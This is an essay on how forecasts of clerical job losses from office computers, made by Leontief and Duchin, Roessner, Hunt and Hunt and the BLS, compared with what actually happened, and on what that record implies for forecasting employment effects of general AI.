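# What Office Computerization Teaches About Forecasting Job Losses from General AI

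## Office computers, clerical jobs and the question they raise for AI

Clerical work consists of recording, copying, checking, filing and passing on information. Secretaries, typists, bookkeepers, file clerks, bank tellers and telephone operators all do this work, and American statisticians now put most of them in a group called office and administrative support. Employers in the United States began using computers for clerical work in the 1950s, and forecasters have repeatedly predicted since then that clerical jobs would soon decline. Clerical workers' share of employment rose until about 1980, however, and has been falling for the four decades since.

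Clerical employment rose until 1980 and then fell, so people can use the record to argue that office machines create office jobs or that they eliminate them, depending on the period they choose. The reasons for the rise and the later fall are more useful for forecasting what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to employment.

### The machines, in order

Offices had machinery well before they had computers. The typewriter, telephone and adding machine all came into use near the end of the nineteenth century, but office work still required a great many people. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), a study for Congress, put labor at about 85 percent of the cost of running an office.

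The first office computers were mainframes, large central machines that processed records in batches. Insurers, banks and government departments used them for payroll, billing and accounts, where clerks had done the arithmetic and sorting. But mainframes could not read an invoice, so clerks had to type every figure on a keypunch, which recorded it as holes in a card. *How 'Automation' Made America Work Harder*, in Zocalo Public Square, quotes a manager in the late 1950s who complained that he had as many clerks as before and more paper than ever. In *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, Upjohn Institute economists Hunt and Hunt (1986) recalculated the census counts using a single set of definitions and found about 75,000 keypunch operators in 1950 and 382,000 in 1980.

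Mainframes mainly processed numbers, but most office workers worked with text. For them, according to the BBC's *How the computer changed the office forever*, the real change was the word processor, which stored text so that typists no longer had to retype a whole page to correct it. The early models of the 1960s were electric typewriters with a magnetic tape attached, and screens followed in the 1970s. Many large employers gathered their typists into central pools around the new equipment. Hunt and Hunt counted just over a million typists in 1970 and 800,000 in 1980, though they warned that it was very hard to attribute such changes to technology alone. The number of stenographers, who took dictation in shorthand, had been falling for longer, from 429,000 in 1950 to 92,000 in 1980, as dictating machines improved and managers changed their habits.

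Personal computers came next, from about 1978 to 1980 in most organizations. Spreadsheets and accounting programs kept the running totals that bookkeepers had kept by hand, and people could find documents on a disk without a file clerk. Computers also made typing tolerable for managers who would never have used a typewriter, and they began to draft their own letters. In those cases, the typing moved from secretaries to their bosses rather than to a machine.

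Computers were then connected in networks. The Office of Technology Assessment anticipated this in 1985 and listed ways that networks and other devices could eliminate data entry, which was probably the largest kind of computer-related clerical work at the time. A hospital's computer could send a bill directly to an insurer's, so nobody had to key it in twice. Customers could enter their own details, as they already did at cash machines. Scanners could read print, and machines might one day understand speech. From the mid-1990s, the web let customers enter their own details for almost everything. A traveler who books a flight online, for example, does the keying a ticket agent would otherwise do.

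These waves overlapped a good deal. Personal computers mostly supplemented the mainframe, and an office in 1985 might well have had a keypunch, a word processor and a personal computer running at once.

### How large the clerical workforce was, and who was in it

How much clerical employment rose and fell depends on which jobs are counted. Hunt and Hunt used the 1970 census categories, which included cashiers, mail carriers, bill collectors and teachers' aides. The NBER's *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022), a summary of work by the economists Marcus Dillender and Eliza Forsythe, covers office and administrative support jobs. In Forked Lightning's *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, the economist David Deming counts a narrower group of financial clerks, secretaries and typists, and other back-office jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by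 major occupational group* gives a recent official figure.

| Count | 1950 | 1980 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | 12% | 19.6% | none |
| NBER | under 12% | about 17% | back to the 1950s level (2019) |
| Forked Lightning | none | 12.7% | 6.8% (2022) |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | none | none | 11.4% (2024) |

Much of the gap between 19.6 and 17 percent comes from the 1980 census, which reorganized the whole list of occupations. Officials moved 1.65 million cashiers from the clerical group to the sales group and similarly reclassified counter clerks. Taking those two occupations out of Hunt and Hunt's 1980 total lowers the clerical share to about 17.5 percent. The Cleveland Fed's *Technology Adoption and the Changing Role and Background of Clerical Workers* (2025) uses a still broader definition of clerical work that includes sales jobs in general.

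Comparing counts that define clerical work differently can exaggerate its decline. Setting Hunt and Hunt's 19.6 percent for 1980 beside the Bureau's 11.4 percent for 2024 gives a drop of about eight percentage points, but about two of those points are cashiers and counter clerks, whose jobs did not disappear. The share has fallen on every count, by nearly half on Deming's list and by about a third on the broader one.

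The number of clerical jobs does not appear to have fallen since 1980, even though their share of employment has, because the rest of the economy grew much faster. The Bureau counted 19.3 million office and administrative support jobs in 2024. Hunt and Hunt's total for 1980, without cashiers and counter clerks, is about 17 million people. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts jobs and the second counts workers, and the categories do not match exactly.

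Most clerical workers were women. According to Hunt and Hunt, women's share of the clerical workforce rose from just over 60 percent in 1950 to nearly 80 percent in 1980. Over the same period, the share of employed women who held clerical jobs rose from about 27 percent to over 35 percent. Secretaries alone numbered more than four million in 1980. Forecasts about office machines were therefore largely about women's work.

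### The vocabulary of a forecast

One imaginary office can illustrate most of the terms a forecaster needs. Suppose an insurer employs ten typists who together spend 400 hours a week producing 1,000 letters. After the insurer buys word processors, the same 1,000 letters take 240 hours. *Hours saved* means the fall in human hours needed to produce one unit of the same output, which here is 40 percent. The word processors have taken over one of the typists' tasks, retyping corrected pages. This is *displacement*, which covers the loss of tasks as well as jobs, whether or not the people affected find other work.

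Letters have become cheaper, so the insurer may send more of them, and we can't yet tell how many typists it will want. *Demand elasticity* is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. For example, if letters become 10 percent cheaper and the insurer sends 5 percent more, the elasticity is 0.5. The insurer would have to send about 1,670 letters a week to keep all ten typists busy. Extra letters are one example of a *compensating mechanism*, any process that restores demand for labor after a machine takes over tasks. Hunt and Hunt pointed to another, which is that people ask for more drafts because redrafting takes so little work on a word processor. The extra drafts can take more labor than the machine saved.

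*New work* consists of tasks or job titles that did not exist before. The best office example is the computer operator. Hunt and Hunt found 868 computer operators in 1950 and about 392,000 in 1980. New work can also be short-lived. The number of people operating tabulating machines, which sorted and added up punched cards, nearly tripled to 27,000 in the 1950s, then fell to about 3,300 by 1980.

A *staffing ratio* is the share of an industry's employees who work in a given occupation. If clerks go from 40 percent of the insurance industry's employees to 35 percent over a few years, the ratio has fallen, and office machines are one possible reason. The ratio can fall even while the number of clerks grows. In finance, the clerical staffing ratio fell between 1972 and 1982, but Hunt and Hunt found that growth in the industry and the economy outweighed this effect by more than six to one, and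 clerical jobs in finance kept increasing.

If the insurer does end up wanting six typists, it can dismiss four or wait for four to leave. *Attrition* is the shrinking of an occupation because nobody replaces the people who leave or retire. If one typist leaves each year, the pool falls to six in four years without any dismissals. The young women who would otherwise have been hired as typists lose out instead, and they are hard to find in any statistics.

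*Reallocation* is the movement of workers from shrinking occupations to other jobs. A *destination occupation* is one that these workers, or people who would once have joined the shrinking occupation, enter instead. In the classic case, AT&T put mechanical switching into more than half of the American telephone network between 1920 and 1940, eliminating most operators' jobs. The economists Feigenbaum and Gross, whose abstract Jayakumar (2023) reproduces, found that later generations of young women were just as likely to have work, because growth in clerical and service jobs made up for the loss. Deming names typist and secretary as the main destinations in Forked Lightning. The women already working as operators did less well.

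A person can lose a task, a job or a livelihood. A secretary who stops retyping letters has lost a task, and may be glad of it. If her employer then closes the typing pool, she loses her job. She loses her livelihood only if she can't find other work that pays enough to live on. Estimates of what machines can do apply directly to tasks. Using them to forecast job losses requires several more assumptions, and forecasting lost livelihoods requires still more.

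### What changes with general AI

General AI here means AI able to do most of the cognitive tasks that people do, including tasks that did not exist when its developers built it. Every earlier office technology handled a narrower range of tasks. Accounting software, for example, could not calm an angry customer.

It is debatable whether any present system meets the definition, but AI is already well established in offices. An AI agent is a program that takes an instruction in ordinary language and carries it out in steps, using email, spreadsheets and databases much as an employee would. At the end of 2026, agents can enter invoices in the accounts, answer routine customer questions by chat or telephone, draft and revise letters, summarize files and arrange meetings. Machine reading and speech recognition, which were still uncertain prospects in 1985, are now common. TechInformed, reporting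 on a Bureau of Labor Statistics analysis, says that a mixture of AI, mobile data capture and software that reads print is replacing data-entry work, and that automated phone systems are replacing switchboard work. The Bureau also lists customer service representatives, who numbered about 2.7 million in 2025, among the occupations with very high exposure to AI.

Large job losses have not followed so far. The unemployment rate among office and administrative support workers was 4.0 percent in June 2026, up from 3.6 percent a year earlier but still below the rate for all workers, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects in its *Employment Projections* (2026) that the group will lose 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, a 4 percent fall and the largest loss of any major occupational group.

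That projection is weaker evidence about AI than it may seem. The Bureau's economists assume that technology will advance at about its historical pace, and they write that their methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if it advances much faster. They also assume full employment in the final year, so the projection cannot show whether AI will cause unemployment.

Office computerization is the closest precedent forecasters have for job losses from general AI. The Office of Technology Assessment defined office work as processing and using information to track, record, direct and support human activities, which could also describe what AI agents now handle. Offices in every industry write letters, keep records and run payrolls, so computers reached all of them, a few tasks at a time over decades, and clerks could not simply move to the same job in an industry without computers. The usual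 alternative precedent is farming. Deming, for example, expects AI eventually to displace administrative assistants and financial clerks as machinery displaced farmhands, though perhaps over half a century. But tractors replaced muscle, and people who left farming could take jobs that needed other abilities. Displaced clerks had to find other jobs that also consisted largely of handling information. For the most part those jobs were still there, because the computers of the time could not do them, whereas general AI could.

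A forecaster in 1975 who wants to predict what will happen to the insurer's ten typists should first check how similar forecasts turned out. She then has to estimate how many hours the word processor will save, how quickly offices will buy it, how many more letters people will send once letters cost less to produce, and which of the typists' tasks people will still do. She also needs some idea of what new work will appear, whether the pool will shrink by attrition or dismissals, and where the typists, and the school-leavers who would have joined them, will go instead. Someone forecasting job losses from general AI has to make the same estimates in the same order, but general AI may also be able to do the remaining tasks, the new work and the jobs that displaced workers would move into.

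## What forecasters predicted for clerical jobs and what happened

A forecast of clerical jobs can be wrong about the direction, size or timing of a change, or about which occupations it affects. A forecaster who expects the number of bank tellers to fall when it grows has the direction wrong. One who expects the number of typists to fall by 6 percent when it falls by half has the direction right but underestimates the loss too much to be useful to typists. A forecaster can also predict a change that happens twenty years later than expected. And a forecast can be close for clerical work as a whole only because it was too optimistic about secretaries and too pessimistic about bill collectors, so the errors offset each other.

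Judging the forecasts fairly also requires counting the same jobs at the start and end of each period. Most of the outcomes below are Bureau of Labor Statistics counts, which allow comparisons between 1984 and 1995 and between 1988 and 2000. The Bureau's clerical group in those years excluded cashiers but included teachers' aides, whose number rose from 594,000 in 1984 to 966,000 in 1995 for reasons that had little to do with office machines.

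### The fears of the 1960s

Hunt and Hunt recall that some observers expected the first office computers to do great harm to clerical employment in the 1960s. They give no figures for those fears, so only the predicted direction can be judged, and it was wrong. The clerical share of jobs rose almost steadily from just under 10% in 1940 until 1970. Recessions did not interrupt the growth in clerical employment. It continued in 1975 while total employment fell, and the only apparent drop between 1958 and 1981 came in 1971, when a change in census codes distorted the figures.

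Forecasts of the technology itself were little better. Many experts thought that electronic transfers would replace paper payments by the early 1980s, and hopes for artificial intelligence were high in the early 1960s. When the Office of Technology Assessment studied financial services in 1984, its analysts first acknowledged that past technology forecasts for the industry had not been very accurate, then made new ones.

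### The forecasts of the early 1980s

Clerical employment fell from 1981 to 1982, for the first time in at least 25 years. The country was in its deepest recession since the 1930s and microprocessors were just reaching offices, so it was hard to tell which had caused the decline. Several researchers published forecasts at about that time. Hunt and Hunt reviewed them in 1986 at the request of a National Academy of Sciences panel on technology and women's employment.

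The gloomiest economy-wide forecast came from the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin of New York University, in *The Impacts of Automation on Employment, 1963-2000* (1984). They used an input-output model, a set of tables showing how much each industry buys from the others and how many workers of each kind it needs to produce its output. They adjusted these tables for robots, computers and electronic office equipment, assuming for instance that a word processor would let a typist do five times as much work. In the scenario that Hunt and Hunt examined, clerical jobs fall by 1.4 percent between 1982 and 1995, from 18.0 to 17.8 million, while all jobs grow by 34 percent. Office machine operators lose 72 percent of their jobs, tellers 18 percent and secretaries 7 percent, but cashiers gain 39 percent.

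Part of that contrast came from how Leontief and Duchin set up their model. They allowed productivity to grow only through computers, so any occupation that computers did not affect had to expand along with output. Farm jobs, which had been shrinking for generations, therefore rise by 46 percent in the model. Leontief and Duchin also scaled total output to fit the available labor force, so their results, like the Bureau's, could not show mass unemployment at any level of automation.

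In *Impact of Office Automation on Office Workers* (1984), J. David Roessner and his colleagues at Georgia Tech forecast clerical work only in banking and insurance, but as far ahead as 2000. They drew up a timetable of coming technologies and sent the assumptions they based on it to eight experts in each industry for two rounds of comment. They divided clerical work into six functions, such as input, processing and communications, and estimated how much time the technologies would save on each. Finally, they estimated how much work there would be by extending each industry's past growth in a straight line.

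Roessner forecast that banks' clerical workforce would grow from 1.10 million in 1980 to 1.26 million in 1990, then fall to 0.82 million by 2000. He expected the insurance workforce to rise slightly from 924,000 in 1980, then fall to 568,000 by 2000. Both declines depended on two breakthroughs. He expected machines that read print and understand speech to be in widespread use by 1992, and he expected artificial intelligence to produce "self-generating" software by 1998. By 2000, he thought, a bank would need 59 percent less clerical labor for the same amount of work.

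Matthew Drennan of Columbia University made a much simpler forecast. In a 1983 study for the Department of Labor, he assumed that six office industries, including banking, insurance and business services, would return to their 1970s growth rates after the recession. He also assumed that clerical staffing ratios would keep falling as they had from 1970 to 1978. He projected that clerical jobs in the six industries would rise from 3.1 million in 1978 to 4.2 million in 1990, or to 3.9 million if productivity grew half a percentage point faster each year. Drennan called his conclusion that clerical jobs would grow more slowly than other jobs in the same industries "firmly based and … difficult to contest."

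The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the official projections. Its economists project employment in several hundred industries and multiply it by each occupation's projected staffing ratio, or share of the industry's jobs. For 1982 to 1995, they expected clerical jobs to grow by 26.5 percent and all jobs by 28.1 percent. They assumed that office machines would slightly lower clerical staffing ratios, which had been rising slowly. Hunt and Hunt noticed that clerical workers were the only major occupational group for which the Bureau projected a reversal of the past trend in these ratios.

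### Hunt and Hunt's verdict

Hunt and Hunt sided with the optimists. They found no persuasive evidence of a coming decline in clerical jobs, and they wrote that "the employment apocalypse is always just ahead" but never arrives. They thought Leontief, Duchin and Roessner had overestimated the machines and the speed of their adoption, ignored the costs of breakdowns and training, and fixed the growth of demand in advance. They also pointed out that an elaborate model can make a forecast look more objective than it is, because its assumptions about technology largely determine the result.

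They also made their own predictions, expecting clerical jobs to grow at the average rate for all jobs or slightly below it. They expected the number of secretaries to grow more slowly than before, but said it "will definitely increase." Jobs dealing with customers would do at least as well as the average, computer-related clerical jobs would grow rapidly, and back-office jobs would grow well below the average rate. They declined to predict much about tellers, because nobody knew how far the public would accept cash machines. They thought ten years was about the limit of useful occupational forecasting.

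| Forecaster and period | Method | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observers in the 1960s | General expectation | Serious harm to clerical employment | Share rose from 12% in 1950 to 19.6% in 1980 | Direction |
| Leontief and Duchin, 1982–95 | Input-output model with assumed labor savings | Clerical jobs, with cashiers: −1.4% | About +24% (1984–95) | Direction |
| Leontief and Duchin, 1982–95 | Same | Tellers: −18% | +10% (1984–95) | Direction |
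| Leontief and Duchin, 1982–95 | Same | Office machine operators: −72% | About +20% (1984–95, nearest match) | Direction |
| Roessner, 1980–2000 | Expert panels and estimated time savings | Bank clerical jobs: −25%, implying 290,000 tellers | 555,000 tellers in 2000 | Probably direction |
| Roessner, 1980–2000 | Same | Insurance clerical jobs: −39% | Claims and policy clerks: +21% (1988–2000) | Probably direction |
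| Drennan, 1978–90 | Extended past trends | Clerical jobs in six industries: +34% | No matching count | Not scored |
| Hunt and Hunt, from 1986 | Judgment on past trends | Clerical growth average or slightly below | 20.5%, against 21.8% for all jobs (1984–95) | Small |
| Hunt and Hunt, from 1986 | Same | More secretaries | +12% (1984–95), then a slight fall by 2000 | Timing |
| Bureau, 1984–95 | Industry growth times staffing ratios | Clerical jobs: +10.5% | +20.5% | Size |
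| Bureau, 1984–95 | Same | Typists: +3.5% | −28% | Direction |
| Bureau, 1988–2000 | Same | Clerical jobs: +11.9% | +15.8% | Size |
| Bureau, 1988–2000 | Same | General secretaries: +13% | −2% | Direction |
| Bureau, 1988–2000 | Same | Typists: −6% | −51% | Size |

### How the pessimists did

Leontief and Duchin were far off on clerical work as a whole, and they overestimated total employment. They expected 144 million jobs in 1995, but there were 130 million. They also expected farm, forestry and fishing jobs to grow by nearly half, but the number stayed at about 3.8 million.

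Leontief and Duchin's least accurate forecast was for office machine operators. The closest match in the Bureau's lists is computer operators, data entry keyers, and duplicating and mailing machine operators. These occupations had 762,000 workers in 1984 and 911,000 in 1995, about four times the 224,000 that Leontief and Duchin expected. Offices replaced the old machines, but people still typed data into the new ones.

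Leontief and Duchin's forecast for secretaries was more accurate than the rest. Their starting figure of nearly five million must include typists and stenographers, since there were only about four million secretaries. The Bureau counted 4.14 million people in the three occupations in 1984 and 4.17 million in 1995, an increase of less than 1 percent. Leontief and Duchin had expected a fall of 7 percent and the Bureau's own economists a rise of about 7 percent, so both missed by similar amounts. By 2000 the total had fallen to 3.95 million, nearly 5 percent below 1984.

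Scoring Roessner's forecast exactly would require a count of clerical workers in banks and insurers that follows his definitions, but parts of it can be checked. He expected tellers to make up 35 percent of banks' clerical workforce in 2000, or about 290,000 people. The Bureau counted 555,000 tellers in all industries that year. Some of them presumably worked outside Roessner's banks, but it is hard to believe that nearly half did. In insurance, the number of claims clerks and policy processing clerks rose from 274,000 in 1988 to 332,000 in 2000. The 2000 figure for those two occupations alone equals about 58 percent of the 568,000 clerical workers Roessner expected in the whole industry.

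Roessner also thought that automation would affect clerical occupations evenly. He forecast that each of twelve groups of bank clerks would need 39 to 47 percent as much time for its work in 2000 as in 1980. Hunt and Hunt objected that past changes had been very uneven. Between 1970 and 1978, the staffing ratio for telephone operators in banks had fallen by 60 percent and the ratio for computer operators had more than doubled, while the clerical share of bank employment had hardly changed. Hunt and Hunt turned out to be right. From 1988 to 2000, the number of typists fell by half and switchboard operators by 11 percent, while tellers grew by 6 percent and insurance claims clerks by 56 percent. Roessner's even pattern might fit a machine that could do every clerical function about equally well, which the machines of the 1990s could not.

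Drennan's forecast is difficult to score because he used the 1970 census list of occupations, which statisticians had stopped using before his target year. His broad prediction that clerical jobs would grow, but more slowly than other jobs, held for the economy as a whole from 1988 to 2000, when clerical jobs grew by 15.8 percent and all jobs by 21.7 percent.

### How the optimists did

Hunt and Hunt forecast total clerical employment almost exactly over ten years, the longest period they thought anyone could forecast. They were also right about customer-facing jobs. The number of receptionists grew by 65 percent between 1988 and 2000, three times the average rate.

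Forecasters did less well on computer-related jobs. Computers had created these jobs, and Hunt and Hunt had written that office automation was not advanced enough to slow their growth. The Bureau's economists also projected that the number of computer operators would grow, by 45 percent between 1984 and 1995 and by 29 percent between 1988 and 2000. It grew by only 11 percent in the first period, half the rate for all jobs, and fell by 12 percent in the second.

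Hunt and Hunt's forecast for secretaries looks right in 1995 and wrong soon afterwards. The number of secretaries rose from 3.05 million in 1984 to 3.40 million in 1995, then fell to 3.37 million in 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did worse. *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* (2003), a review by Bureau economists Alpert and Auyer, reports that the agency projected an increase in general secretaries (all but legal and medical ones) from 2.90 to 3.29 million, a gain of 385,000. Their number fell by 59,000. The Bureau's later summary, *Evaluating 1988–2000 employment projections* (2004), gives two causes, neither of them obscure in 1988: office technology made secretaries more productive, and managers took over more of the routine work.

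The typist forecasts are more instructive because the Bureau's economists knew what was happening and still underestimated it. In 1982 they projected that the number of typists would grow by 16 percent by 1995. Two years later they cut the projected growth to 3.5 percent, and in 1988 they projected a 6 percent decline by 2000. Each revision moved in the right direction, but the number of typists fell much further, from 922,000 in 1984 to 662,000 in 1995 and 482,000 in 2000.

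According to Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri (1997) in *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections*, the analysts thought it clear in 1984 that word processors would reduce demand for typists. They lowered the staffing ratios, but not by enough. They assumed that many offices already had the equipment, so they did not expect the decline to speed up. In effect, they treated the spread of word processors as nearly finished, when personal computers were about to bring word processing to managers' desks.

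Assuming more automation would not correct every official projection, because Alpert and Auyer found errors in both directions in the same set. The Bureau's economists underestimated automation among typists and secretaries but overestimated it in factories and shops. They expected automation to hold job growth for machine operators, fabricators and laborers to 1 percent between 1988 and 2000, but these jobs grew by nearly 14 percent. They also expected bar code readers to restrain the growth of cashier jobs, which grew at twice the average rate.

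### Right answers from wrong estimates

Errors like these partly cancel when added up. For 1988 to 2000, according to Alpert and Auyer, the Bureau projected over a million too many secretaries, stenographers and typists. It also projected about 401,000 too few adjusters, investigators and collectors, and 364,000 too few office supervisors. The projection for the whole clerical group was only 3.4 percent below the actual figure.

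Errors can also cancel within a single occupation. Of the 338 occupations Alpert and Auyer examined, file clerks had the most accurate projection. The Bureau projected 290,000 for 2000, and there were 290,000. But a projection multiplies an estimate of industry size by an estimate of staffing ratios, and Alpert and Auyer tested the two estimates separately. For file clerks, combining the projected staffing ratios with the actual industry sizes gave an error of 12 percent, and combining the actual ratios with the projected sizes gave an error of 11 percent. These errors happened to cancel. Similarly, the final projection for tellers was off by less than 2 percent, but the two tests gave errors of 18 and 15 percent.

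The two tests show that the error in the Bureau's forecast for typists came mainly from the staffing ratios. The error is 129 percent with the actual industry totals and the projected staffing ratios, but 12 percent with the actual staffing ratios and the projected industry totals. Knowing how fast every industry would grow would have made the forecast worse, because faster growth than expected had offset part of the error in the staffing ratios. Errors came mainly from staffing ratios in more than half of all occupations, and mainly from industry growth in about a fifth. This matters for AI because forecasters' judgments about technology enter the calculation through the staffing ratios.

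A projection and a later count can also match by accident when they define clerical work differently. The Bureau's 1982 projection put clerical employment in 1995 at 23.7 million, the same as its count for that year, but only the projection included cashiers. Adding cashiers raises the count to 26.8 million. Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri explain that the Bureau never evaluated that projection because it had changed its list of occupations too much in the meantime.

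### Was the Bureau better than a simple guess?

The Bureau's record looks less impressive when compared with much simpler methods. *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005) compares the projections that the Bureau published in 1989 with those of "naive" models, which assume either that the latest figure will persist or that the change of the previous twelve years will repeat itself. In most cases the Bureau's projections were about as accurate as the naive ones.

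The Bureau of Labor Statistics did project the size of the labor force more accurately than the naive estimate. It projected 141.1 million for 2000, compared with a naive estimate of 134.8 million and a true figure of 140.9 million. But Stekler and Thomas found offsetting errors here too. The Census Bureau's population estimate was too low, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics had overestimated the proportion of people who would work. If the population estimate had been right, the projection would have been 3.8 million too high.

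A rougher test is whether the Bureau correctly predicted which occupations would grow and which would shrink. Alpert and Auyer report that it got the direction right for about 70 percent of them. Because 232 of the 338 occupations grew, a forecaster who predicted growth for all of them would have been right 69 percent of the time, and the Bureau was right about only two more occupations than that. It was weakest at predicting decline, projecting it for only 32 of the 106 occupations that shrank.

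Large reversals were less common. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Assessing the 1988-2000 employment growth projections*, the projections for twelve occupations were off by five growth categories, meaning the Bureau had projected much faster than average growth for an occupation that declined, or the reverse. For example, it projected that the number of travel agents would grow by 54 percent, but the number fell by 6 percent.

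The Bureau's economists deserve credit for projecting that clerical staffing ratios would turn downward. Extending the trend of the thirty years before 1982 would have shown clerical workers taking a growing share of jobs. In 1988 the Bureau projected that the clerical share of all jobs would slip from 18.7 to 18.1 percent by 2000. The actual share fell to 17.8 percent.

### Wrong or early?

The pessimists were arguably early. Leontief and Duchin's figures imply that clerical workers' share of all jobs would fall from about 17 percent in 1982 to about 12 percent in 1995. The share barely changed over those years, but by 2019 it had fallen about that far on Dillender and Forsythe's count, perhaps two decades late, though the definitions are not identical. The technologies in Roessner's forecast also arrived, and AI systems now write software, a prospect Hunt and Hunt considered too speculative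 to base policy on.

This defense is weak, because any prediction of decline comes true eventually if its date is ignored. These predictions had dates, and the dates were wrong. Leontief and Duchin also forecast a fall in the number of clerical jobs, not only in their share of employment, and four decades later the number does not appear to be below its 1980 level. A 25-year-old who avoided a teller's job in 1984 because of their forecast would have given up at least sixteen years of work in a growing occupation.

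Timing also matters in judging the optimists. Hunt and Hunt defended their outlook partly on the grounds that earlier alarms had proved false. That was good evidence about the next ten years, and they claimed little beyond that, but it was no evidence that the clerical share of employment would hold up for forty. A reader who took it that way in 1986 would have been badly misled. Nor did it show that particular occupations were safe. By their own figures, the number of typists fell by about a fifth in the 1970s, while clerical employment as a whole boomed.

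Forecast accuracy varied by occupation and by claim. The pessimists expected the declines in the clerical share of employment and in secretarial jobs too soon. They were clearly wrong about office machine operators up to 2000, and wrong about tellers until at least then. Official forecasters were late to predict the decline in typists.

### Reading the current projections

The Bureau currently projects a loss of about 750,000 clerical jobs by 2035. Its projections of total clerical employment for 1995 and 2000 were too low by 8.3 and 3.4 percent. Errors of that size today would come to roughly 1.5 million and 600,000 jobs. The projected loss falls between the two, so the Bureau's past accuracy is not enough to establish whether total clerical employment will rise or fall.

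The projections for single occupations deserve less trust. The average error across the 338 occupations for 1988 to 2000 was 23 percent, though it was smaller for large occupations. Alpert and Auyer describe the projections as conservative because too many were close to average growth. The Bureau projected that five occupations would grow by more than 60 percent, but 39 did. It has tried to correct this by raising the threshold in its guidelines for a very significant change in a staffing ratio, from 20 percent in the 1980s to 50 percent by the mid-1990s. The 1988 projections came before that change, so current projections may be better than the 1988 errors suggest.

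Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri sensibly suggest that people who use such forecasts ask whether a perfect one would have changed their decision. A planner who needed a rough count of the country's clerical workers in 2000 could safely have relied on the Bureau's forecast. But a student who chose a secretarial course in 1989 because of the 385,000 extra jobs forecast might well have chosen something else with a perfect forecast.

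Both rounds of projections scored here covered years in which computers spread fast enough to halve the number of typists, yet the Bureau's economists still projected too few clerical jobs overall. Their projections were too high for some occupations, but this was offset by projections that were too low for bill collectors, receptionists, supervisors and general office clerks, whose work the machines of the time did not take over. If technology advances faster than the historical pace that current projections assume, and AI can do those jobs as well, the errors will no longer cancel, and a projection that is too high for one occupation is likely to be too high for the rest.

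## Estimating how much labor a machine saves and how fast it spreads

The Bureau's economists misjudged typists mainly because they misjudged staffing ratios. Behind any future staffing ratio for typists is an estimate of how much typing time machines will save across the whole country, which is the product of three quantities:

*Hours saved = share of working time affected × saving on that time × share of workers using the machine*

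The time affected is the part of the week people spend on tasks the machine can speed up or take over. The saving is the fraction of that time the machine removes for someone who uses it. The imaginary insurer's word processors saved 40 percent of its typists' time. If only half the country's typists had word processors, the average saving across all typists would be 20 percent.

If the amount of work stays the same, a 20 percent saving in hours removes a fifth of the jobs. Keeping them all would take 25 percent more work, because the volume must grow to 1 ÷ (1 − the share of hours saved) times its old level.

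### Leontief and Duchin's inputs

Leontief and Duchin published their assumptions, so anyone can check the arithmetic. According to Hunt and Hunt, they assumed that word processing would affect all of a typist's time and save 80 percent of it, and that 70 percent of typists would have the equipment by 1990. Multiplying these shares (1.0 × 0.8 × 0.7) gives a 56 percent saving in typing hours. The same typing would then take 44 percent of the old hours, so offices would need about 2.3 times as much typing to keep every typist busy.

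For secretaries, Leontief and Duchin kept the saving and the adoption rate and changed only the time affected. They assumed that 24 percent of secretaries typed full time and that the rest typed for a fifth of their day, which makes typing 39 percent of secretaries' time. Multiplying 0.39 by 0.8 by 0.7 gives 0.22, so 28 percent growth in secretaries' work would be enough to keep the jobs. This leaves out the further savings they assumed from networks linking office machines. A growing economy can produce 28 percent more office work in a decade or so, but it is unlikely to produce the 127 percent more needed to keep typists' jobs. Secretaries' jobs did later hold up better than typists' jobs.

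Percentages of this kind are easy to misread. A machine that saves 80 percent of a typist's time increases output per hour fivefold, a gain of 400 percent, but Hunt and Hunt reported it as 500 percent. The error makes little difference when the savings are that large. It matters more with modest figures, because a 50 percent gain in output per hour saves only a third of the time, while a 50 percent saving in time doubles output.

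### Where the inputs went wrong

The main support for the 80 percent figure was an unsigned 1978 article in the trade magazine *Administrative Management*, which put the increase in output from word processing at 500 to 1,000 percent. Leontief and Duchin also cited studies with much lower results. Some, including one of a Wall Street law firm, supported savings of up to 50 percent, and one of a research organization found 20 percent. The 80 percent figure was near the bottom of the magazine's range but well above the other results they cited.

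| Inputs | Typists: hours saved | Growth needed to keep jobs | Secretaries: hours saved | Growth needed to keep jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% saving, 70% of workers | 56% | 127% | 22% | 28% |
| 50% saving, 70% of workers | 35% | 54% | 14% | 16% |
| 20% saving, 70% of workers | 14% | 16% | 5% | 6% |
| 80% saving, 25% of workers | 20% | 25% | 8% | 9% |

With the research organization's figure, the threat to typists almost disappears. Hunt and Hunt thought that savings as large as 80 percent were possible only for very repetitive work, such as legal briefs in which only a few sections change. They also pointed out that many offices had only one secretary. A machine might free a third of her day, but her employer would still need her for the remaining work.

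Leontief and Duchin's calculation also left out the hours of work that the machines created. Hunt and Hunt cite a 1981 finding by John Leslie King and Kenneth Kraemer that the total cost of computing was rising even as hardware got cheaper. Firms were hiring people to evaluate software, maintain systems and coordinate users, and maintaining a system each year cost at least 20 percent of what it had cost to develop. When one part of a connected system broke down, work could stop elsewhere. Ordinary accounting hid most of these costs, so managers seldom knew what their computers cost.

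Suppose the insurer's word processors save 160 typing hours a week but need 40 hours of technical support and training. The typists lose 160 hours of work, while the insurer as a whole saves only 120. A forecaster needs the 160 to predict typists' jobs and the 120 to predict total employment. Similarly, when managers took over some typing themselves, secretaries lost hours of work that the firm as a whole did not save.

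In the mid-1980s these extra costs were about as large as the cost of the equipment. Roessner (1985), in *Market Penetration of Office Automation Equipment; Trends and Forecasts*, estimated that American employers may have spent as much as $20 billion on training and implementation in 1982 alone. He also quoted the market research firm International Data Corporation, which expected $195 billion of office automation spending between 1983 and 1987 to save only $110 billion of labor. The firm told customers to look for the remaining benefit in faster turnaround, better service and smarter decisions. If employers bought the machines partly for those reasons, their spending is a poor guide to the hours they saved.

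### How slowly the machines reached the desks

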